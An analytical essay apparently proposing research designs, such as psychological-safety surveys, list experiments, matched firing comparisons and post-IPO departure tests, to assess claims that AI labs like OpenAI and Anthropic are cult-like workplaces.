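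Nobody has counted cult-like companies, so the base rate is unknown and any overall probability for OpenAI or Anthropic is close to guesswork. The likelihood ratios are easier to estimate, at least roughly. Disney, a rock-and-asphalt company and all four labs describe their work in lofty terms, so the true ratio for a grand mission can't be far above 1.

Multiplying likelihood ratios to combine pieces of evidence works only if the pieces are independent. Several articles that repeat one investor's remark about Amodei count as one piece. Companies that punish dissent also tend to make leaving hard, so finding both is weaker evidence than multiplying their ratios would suggest.

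The arithmetic also treats punished dissent as a symptom of cult-likeness, whereas most of the published definitions make it part of what "cult-like" means. It is therefore clearer to ask whether OpenAI punishes doubters, a question with a factual answer. The firing of a critic is evidence that it does. How strong that evidence is depends on how often similar employees who never criticized the company also lose their jobs.

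### The Group Psychological Abuse Scale

Researchers have several ways to measure what goes on inside a group, including a questionnaire designed with cults in mind. Chambers, Langone and colleagues (1994), in *The Group Psychological Abuse Scale*, developed it from the answers of 308 former members of 101 groups. Respondents rate 28 statements from 1 ("not at all characteristic") to 5 ("very characteristic"), with seven statements each on compliance, exploitation, mind control and anxious dependency. Totals can run from 28 to 140, with a midpoint of 84, and the former members' groups averaged about 111.

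Answers to the scale's questions were fairly consistent with one another (alpha was 0.81, out of a maximum of 1), but a consistent scale can still measure the wrong thing. Most of the respondents had contacted organizations that warn people about cults, only about 35 percent of the questionnaires came back, and nobody in the sample came from an ordinary group. The study therefore couldn't show that the scale distinguishes cults from ordinary groups. More encouragingly, a master's thesis that Chambers and colleagues cite found that former members of a church that many people call a cult scored their church much higher than former members of a mainstream Christian student group scored their group.

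Later work has the same limitation. *Psychometric properties of the Spanish version of the Group Psychological Abuse Scale* reports results from 61 self-identified former members of manipulative groups. In *Development and validation of the Psychological Abuse Experienced in Groups Scale*, Saldaña and colleagues (2017) tested a newer questionnaire on 138 people who already considered their former groups abusive.

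The 1994 scale would be a poor way to assess an AI lab. Some of its statements, such as that recruiting and raising money are major goals, fit almost any start-up. "Members feel they are part of a special elite" got the highest average rating, 4.86, and Google employees would probably rate it highly too. Other statements are about divine leaders, eternal damnation and rules for members' sex lives, which no lab is likely to match.

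As a result, the total could miss a very controlling company. If employees gave the maximum rating to all seven mind-control statements and to five others, including that the company threatens outside critics, and the minimum to the rest, the company would score 76, below the midpoint. Researchers could report the mind-control statements separately, but one of them is that the group "uses coercive persuasion and mind control", so anybody who had read an article calling their employer a cult would know what the researchers were testing. Chambers and colleagues wondered whether some corporate groups might score high, and they restricted the scale to research.

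Rodríguez-Carballeira, Saldaña and colleagues report that researchers have looked for this kind of abuse outside religion, including in elite sports teams. But abuse at work may have a different purpose from abuse in cults. *Preliminary Taxonomy of Psychological Abuse Strategies* (Rodríguez-Carballeira, Escartín and colleagues, 2013) compared manipulative groups, couples and workplaces, and concluded that workplace bullies usually try to drive their target out, whereas cults try to subdue theirs.

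If the October firings at OpenAI were retaliation, they look more like workplace bullying than cult-like control, because OpenAI got rid of three people and made no visible attempt to bring them back into line. A study of the labs should therefore examine how managers treat critics they want to keep.

### Measures from ordinary workplaces

Amy Edmondson's psychological safety scale would suit a lab much better. Edmondson, an American management scholar, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks with one another, such as admitting an error or asking for help. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), she measured it in 51 teams at a manufacturing company. Employees rated seven statements, including ones about whether they could raise difficult issues and whether colleagues would hold a mistake against them. Teams with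 higher scores sought more feedback and discussed errors more openly, and these behaviors were associated with better performance.

The scale is well validated. *Psychological Safety*, a 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues, combined 136 samples covering more than 22,000 people. Researchers could also compare a lab's scores with those of the many ordinary teams that have completed the scale.

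The survey covers a team's daily work but leaves out the company's beliefs. An engineer at Anthropic might be comfortable reporting a bug or disagreeing with her manager about a launch, but still be afraid to say that the company should stop building frontier models. Researchers would need to add questions about doubting the mission and contradicting a founder, and test them at other companies before using them at the labs.

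The Organizational Culture Profile measures values. O'Reilly, Chatman and David Caldwell introduced it in *People and Organizational Culture* (1991). Employees sort 54 short descriptions, such as "being innovative", into nine piles, from most to least characteristic of their company. Other people sort the same descriptions by what they want from an employer. The correlation between the two rankings shows how well a person fits the company. In the 1991 study, people who fit well tended to be more satisfied and committed a year later, and were more likely to still be there after two years.

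Having recruits sort descriptions of workplace values before their first day and again a year later could help settle whether a lab hires people who already share its values or changes their values after they join. *Matching People and Organizations* (Chatman, 1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight large accounting firms and found evidence of both. Recruits who already shared a firm's values settled in faster, and those who took part in more of its social and training activities came to fit it better. At a lab, a close match between recruits' values and the lab's on arrival would point to selection. A large shift toward the lab's values during the first year would be worth investigating, but it wouldn't be enough to show that the lab is cult-like, since auditors at ordinary accounting firms shifted too.

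The profile can't detect coercion, because employees who agree freely and employees who are afraid to disagree might produce the same rankings.

Other researchers measure culture without asking employees anything. In *Duality in Diversity* (2020), Matthew Corritore, Amir Goldberg and Sameer Srivastava used software to find the cultural topics in anonymous online reviews of nearly 500 listed companies. Profitability was lower at companies where employees disagreed more about what the culture was. Companies where each employee expressed a wider variety of cultural ideas had higher market valuations and more patents.

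Employee reviews could be used to measure how much employees differ in describing their company and how wide a range of terms they use. A cult-like lab ought to score low on both measures. A low score on only the first would suggest a strong culture whose people still think in different ways. The reviews are easy to collect, and comparable ones exist for thousands of firms. But reviewers are volunteers, some have grudges, and an employee who fears that her employer could identify her won't write a review.

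Studying internal messages avoids the problem of relying on volunteers. In *Enculturation Trajectories* (2018), Srivastava, Goldberg and colleagues analyzed about 10 million emails from 601 employees of a technology company to see how quickly newcomers adopted their colleagues' style of language. Those who adapted slowly were more likely to lose their jobs, and those who adapted and later drifted away were more likely to quit. The company was unremarkable, so some pressure to talk like one's colleagues is normal.

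Messages also can't show what people believe. *Two-Sided Cultural Fit* separates sharing a company's values from perceiving them accurately, and argues that the two affect behavior differently. An employee may write like a believer because she shares the company's values or because she has learned how believers write. Collecting the messages would also seriously invade employees' privacy, and at a lab whose staff already worry about surveillance, the study could frighten people into silence.

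### A study that could answer the question

Researchers would need to combine several kinds of evidence. At least two of the four labs would have to cooperate, and preferably all of them. A university team that takes no money from the labs or their critics should run the study and keep the data.

The study should compare each lab with several companies of similar size, growth, pay and location. At least one should have an equally grand mission, such as a vaccine developer, and another should match the lab's pay and secrecy, as some trading firms do. Without these comparisons, the researchers would probably blame AI labs for conditions found at any rich, fast-growing employer.

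The team would survey a random sample of current employees and everyone who left in the past three years, working from complete staff lists rather than relying on volunteers. The survey would include Edmondson's seven statements and new questions about the mission, the founders and contact with outsiders.

Even in an anonymous survey, some people won't admit to being afraid. A list experiment gives them more protection. Researchers show half the respondents four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work", and ask only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four plus "I have kept quiet about a concern because I feared for my job." Nobody reveals which statements apply. If the first half averages 1.9 and the second 2.2, about 30 percent have kept quiet out of fear. The method needs many respondents. Even with 1,000 in each half, the margin of error would typically be about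 nine percentage points.

Records would then show whether the fear of punishment is justified. The most valuable comparison is between critics and similar colleagues. Researchers would identify critics from evidence that predates any punishment, such as a signed petition or a post on an internal channel. They would match each critic with colleagues who had the same kind of job, seniority, length of service and earlier performance ratings, and follow everyone for two years. Matching by job is essential because safety staff have more opportunities than most employees to break rules on handling information. Researchers should also count firings separately from resignations, since people who think a company is reckless often leave by choice.

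The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the "pacing the frontier" petition would be a good group to follow. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of comparable colleagues lose their jobs in a year. About 20 of the signatories would then lose their jobs even if OpenAI didn't care about the petition, and the number would rarely exceed 29 by chance. If 40 lost their jobs, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The three people fired in October are too few for this method to be much use.

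The team would also collect every exit contract from the period, including any side letters, and the logs of papers that staff submitted for approval. Reviewers who don't know the outcome would rate each paper on how useful it would be to competitors and how embarrassing to the company. If embarrassing papers were approved less often than less embarrassing ones that were equally useful to competitors, the company was protecting its image. Researchers who expect a refusal may never write the paper, so the survey should ask about that too.

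### Deciding in advance what counts

Critics and defenders of the labs can both fit almost any result to their views after seeing it, so the team should publish its thresholds before collecting data. Nobody has established the right thresholds, so those below are a starting point for argument.

| Evidence | Supports the charge | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Firings of critics | At least twice the rate for matched colleagues, with a clearly smaller gap at comparison companies | Within a fifth of the rate for matched colleagues |
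| Silence out of fear | At least 15 percentage points more common than at comparison companies | No more common than at comparison companies |
| Exit contracts | Leavers must give up the right to criticize or lose pay or shares they have earned | No leaver faced such a choice in the past two years |
| Refused papers | Managers refuse embarrassing papers at least twice as often as others of equal use to competitors | Refusal rates are about the same |
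| Outside contact | At least one in ten employees report pressure to avoid critics, friends or former colleagues | Fewer than one in fifty report it |

Firings of critics should count most. A lab would count as cult-like if it crossed the supporting threshold for firings and for at least two of the other four rows. It would not count as cult-like if it met the opposing threshold for firings and for at least three of the others. Any other combination would leave the question open, as would a survey response rate below half. Because Lifton thought totalism comes and goes, the team should repeat the study a year later.

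A lab that refuses to take part might have something to hide, or just cautious lawyers. Its score should stay "unknown".

Like the scoring rule, this design could miss manipulation too gentle to produce any critics. Sorting value descriptions from before and after the first year would give some warning of such manipulation, but it couldn't distinguish it from persuasion by good arguments.

### Will employees leave once they can sell?

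Anthropic's stock listing is a natural test of how far money explains its high retention. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), current and former employees, consultants, officers and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares on the first day of trading. Nobody outside the company knows how many they sold. Investors traded 857 million shares that day, but people who had just bought shares in the offering could have sold most of those.

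Restrictions lift on about 303 million more shares on each of December 15 and January 5, and on about 353 million more on each of January 19 and February 2. Another 1.7 billion follow soon after Anthropic reports its results for 2026. These later totals include outside investors' and business partners' shares, so they don't show how many shares staff can sell.

If employees stayed mainly for the money, departures should rise after these dates, especially among people who have already earned nearly all their shares. EconoTimes reports the investor Paul Kedrosky's view that newer employees hold stock at much higher prices than early employees do. Newer employees have less to cash in, and many will be waiting for shares they haven't earned yet, so researchers should compare people who joined at about the same time. The drop in the share price, from $111.50 at the opening to $88.30 by the end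 of the second day, is another complication, because some people will wait for the price to recover before they sell.

Some employees normally leave after a company goes public. In *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), the economist Shai Bernstein compared technology companies that went public with others that filed to do so and then withdrew, and found that skilled inventors were more likely to leave the ones that went public. If Anthropic went public and its long-serving staff left at the usual rate, that would be evidence against the company having an unusual hold over them. If hardly any left within a year, money would be a poor explanation for their loyalty. But they might be staying because they love the work, so this would be evidence of devotion and not of control.

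Former employees' accounts may be more useful than the number of departures. A former employee who has sold her shares no longer loses money when Anthropic looks bad, and she may be rich enough not to need a reference. The charge would be much harder to believe if dozens of people in that position described a demanding but open company, and much easier to believe if they independently described being punished for doubt, with dates and documents.

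### Do employees follow a leader who changes course?

Another natural test arises when a leader drops a founding commitment, since charisma in Weber's sense would carry employees along whatever his reasons.

Anthropic's staff have already experienced this with the promise to pause, but no published survey recorded what they thought beforehand. Researchers could prepare for the next occasion by asking employees now which commitments they consider essential. A good one to ask about is Amodei's promise, made on the day of the listing, that business and political pressure would not set the pace of AI development. Mowshowitz interprets the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow frontier development alone and expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. Those positions could easily conflict with the promise.

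Staying at the company afterward would prove little, since people stay for many reasons. A change of opinion is more informative, but researchers have to separate the effect of the leader's authority from that of his arguments. The political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope found a way to do this in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), using issues on which Donald Trump had taken both liberal and conservative positions at various times. They told some Americans about his liberal position, others about his conservative one, and others about neither. Many Republicans moved toward whichever position they had heard was his.

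Researchers could show employees at a lab the case for dropping a commitment and tell only half of them that the leader supports dropping it. Among employees who had previously called the commitment essential, if most of those told about the leader's support now agreed and few of the others did, reverence for him would be a reasonable explanation. If his support made no difference, or employees objected openly and kept their jobs, this would count against the charge that the lab is cult-like. OpenAI, DeepMind and xAI would need the same test, since their leaders also change their minds.

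### Who could get the records?

Courts have the strongest powers to obtain private documents, and lawsuits have already produced some of the best evidence about the labs, including Sutskever's deposition and Amodei's 2022 memo. A wrongful-dismissal case by one of the researchers OpenAI fired in October could reveal the records behind the firings. But a settlement could keep those records private, and a lawsuit covers only a few people, so it can't show how common a practice is.

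Regulators can examine the treatment of many employees at once. The Securities and Exchange Commission, for example, can demand a company's exit contracts. In September 2024 it penalized seven companies, including Equifax and TransUnion, over agreements that discouraged people from reporting wrongdoing or collecting whistleblower rewards. Credit bureaus aren't generally considered cult-like, so a restrictive contract is weaker evidence of a cult-like company than it may seem. A state attorney general or labor agency could also examine dismissals, though usually only after a complaint.

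Auditors who already examine a lab's models could gather much of the evidence if their remit also covered personnel records. They could compare how the lab treats critics with how it treats other staff, and publish only the totals. The labs would have to agree to this, or a law would have to require it.

The labs could also let outside researchers survey their employees. Anthropic surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025). Asking similar employees whether they have ever kept quiet out of fear would not be much harder, but they would answer more honestly if Anthropic never saw the individual replies.

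Stock-market filings already provide some relevant evidence. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that about 94 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages describe risks. The company warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that this concern exists "within our organization". This confirms that some employees are worried, but doesn't show what happens to those who aren't. Mowshowitz thinks the filing understates both the danger and what the company would sacrifice for safety. People who treat a doctrine as sacred would probably not soften it for investors, although securities lawyers strongly influence such documents. The filing also describes Amodei's reputation as a business risk, a common warning at companies with famous founders.

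Filings are less helpful on how employees fare. US rules require a listed company to disclose how many people it employs, but not how many leave or why. Officers and directors must report their share sales within two business days, but ordinary employees don't have to. Companies do normally have to file their main stock plans, which can show whether the company can take back shares that people have earned. Alphabet's filings cover Google as a whole and reveal almost nothing about DeepMind's staff.

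The limited votes that Anthropic gives its employees may eventually produce better evidence. Listed companies must publish the results of shareholder votes, so if the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust ever clash over a matter employees can vote on, outsiders may be able to see which side the employees took.
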